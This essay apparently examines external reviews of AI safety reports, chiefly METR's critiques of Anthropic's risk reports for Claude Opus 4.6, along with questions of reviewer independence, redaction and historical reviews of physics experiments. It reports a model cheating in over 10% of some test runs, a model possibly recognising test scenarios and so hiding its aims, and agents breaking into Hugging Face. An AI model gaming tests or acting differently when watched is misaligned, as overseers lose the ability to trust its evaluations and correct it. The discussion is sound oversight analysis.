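METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, gives the clearest record of changes. Anthropic sent METR the report on 11 February, answered more than two dozen questions, and received a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised the report by 3 March, and METR then removed two significant and six minor issues from its list.

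METR raised two significant issues. The first was that Anthropic had considered mainly reinforcement learning when it argued that dangerous goals were unlikely to arise, though they might also arise in earlier training on text or in fine-tuning. The second was that Anthropic should have stated clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally in a form that a test could prove wrong.

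An automatic scan of training tasks, meant to find any that reward power-seeking, had failed on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic also told METR privately that people had looked at those tasks and found nothing more worrying there. Together with other new information, this led METR to downgrade its objection from significant to minor.

Larger disputes remained. METR thought that Opus 4.6 could probably recognise Anthropic's artificial test scenarios, so good behaviour in them was weak evidence of alignment. It had also found misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment missed. In one set of METR's tasks, the model cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR was therefore "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims. Its recommendations included monitoring nearly all internal use of Anthropic's coding tool, instead of 10% of it.

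METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It admitted that it was more confident in this because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

A second review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), directly questioned a survey result. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Opus 4.6 could not soon replace a junior researcher, and reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. But the lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 could have chosen it while thinking the chance was 40%.

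The sample was also small. If 17% of all staff believed the threshold had been met, a random group of 16 would include none of them about one time in 20. Five of the 16 initially gave a more worrying answer. After Anthropic contacted them, four indicated that the threshold had not been met, and the fifth never answered the question directly.

METR suggested adding an answer such as "below 1%" to the survey, asking more people and using neutral wording. It expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the fifth employee and to add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because it had other evidence. It called the report's evidence inadequate to show this.

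In this second review, METR objected that AI could create the feared risks by greatly speeding up research, long before it could do all the research alone. That objection became more important within months. The latest review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on 5 November and is about that kind of speed-up. In it, METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

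Anthropic's public August report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The objection passes the test even though the numbers barely differ, because the speed-up may already have crossed a warning threshold set at 2.

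Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, but he did not yet offer a correction.

METR also reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. According to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned Anthropic's methods but agreed that the risk is low.

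### Objections about the reviewer

Some important criticisms fail the test because they do not concern a step in the safety argument. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that it is not, because METR lacks the independence, staff and authority. Some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges compares this to accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

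None of this identifies a mistake in METR's work, and how much it matters depends on what others can check. Kent could correct the RHIC reviewers, whatever their motives, because they had published their calculations. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers then have to rely largely on METR's word, so a doubt about METR becomes a defeater for the assessment as evidence.

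An endorsement can be weaker evidence when the reviewer is friendly to the company. As a hypothetical example, suppose a reader thinks a company's report is as likely to be sound as unsound. If an independent reviewer would endorse 90% of sound reports and 20% of unsound ones, an endorsement raises the probability that this report is sound to 82%. If a friendlier reviewer would endorse 90% of sound reports and 60% of unsound ones, an endorsement raises it only to 60%.

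Anthropic accepts part of the criticism. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, and announces that a METR team now has access similar to employees'. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that companies still decide whether to grant such access. Until recently, Anthropic could also veto publication of METR's reviews. METR reports that Anthropic never used the veto to change a conclusion, but even an unused veto can influence reviewers.

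A company can also leave an available check unused. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the trust that helps govern Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

The test applies even less to objections about who bears the risk and how much is acceptable. Two people can agree that a machine has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone and still disagree about whether to switch it on. Kent's risk limits and Häggström's demand for consent concern that decision, and they can rule out a project even if every technical claim about it is correct.

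### Critics without the vocabulary

Requiring critics to name the step in an argument that they dispute favours people who know the field. Wagner's question about black holes in 1999 led physicists to examine strangelets, which he had not asked about. CERN set up its 2007 safety group partly because of questions from journalists and the public. Someone with no training who asks whether an AI might only be pretending to behave has found the weak inference from behaviour in tests to behaviour in real use, without knowing the term "evaluation awareness". Reviewers can turn such a question into a defeater themselves instead of rejecting it because the critic didn't name a step.

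In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two writers who say they have no special knowledge of AI apply much the same test to those who warn of disaster. They have long criticised environmental predictions of catastrophe, and they reasonably ask for the pathways, assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking claims about AI risk. But they also say they see little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face breach acted of their own volition, without saying what evidence would change their minds, so by their own standard the objection needs more work. It also does little to lessen the danger, since the agents broke into the company whether or not anyone calls this volition.

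Even experts can struggle to apply the test when they share no theory. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and says it has no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine people. Companies rarely make safety claims that outsiders can cleanly verify or disprove. Without a shared theory, the two sides may also disagree about what counts as a technical question. When Loosemore's critics asked why an AI would care what its programmers had meant, they thought they had found a missing premise, while he thought they were repeating an error he had already refuted.

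The opponents can make progress by agreeing, before an experiment, on which result would count against each of them. METR similarly asked Anthropic to state which tasks its model could not do. With such a claim, people who hold different theories can watch the same test and agree on whether the claim failed.

### Does writing for the public spoil a review?

In June 2008 Yudkowsky compared LA-602, the report on igniting the atmosphere, with the RHIC review. LA-602 said that disaster remained possible and called for more work. He thought the RHIC review read as public relations. He attributed the difference to the audience, because scientists who admit any uncertain danger in public may lose their funding. He concluded that an honest assessment under present conditions would require a classified project and a report kept from the public for fifty years.

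One reader replied that secrecy was probably not the cause. Teller and his colleagues could admit doubts because the military would fund their work anyway, while the RHIC reviewers had no such protection. Another reader said that a secret report cannot help society decide which risks to take, and that scientists who have spent years on a machine may be biased in private too.

A simpler explanation is that LA-602 was based on much less evidence than the RHIC review, which left more room for doubt. Other reviews do not fit Yudkowsky's pattern either. The closed Berkeley review of 1979 was one page long, while Giddings and Mangano publicly admitted which possibilities they could not strictly exclude. Kent could correct the first version of Busza and colleagues' review only because it was public.

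Yudkowsky was right that authors may be more candid in private. Brinsa reports that the confidential version of Anthropic's August report gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public version said only that AI had not yet reached that factor. But outsiders know about the difference because METR read the confidential version and Anthropic left this part in METR's findings, though it had the right to redact non-public information.

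McCandlish defends keeping much of the evidence confidential. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster and increase the risk. Cotra wants much more of the evidence made public, because a field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. If McCandlish is right about the danger, some details will have to stay secret, but a company can still publish its central estimate, how uncertain it is, and which objections its reviewers still hold.
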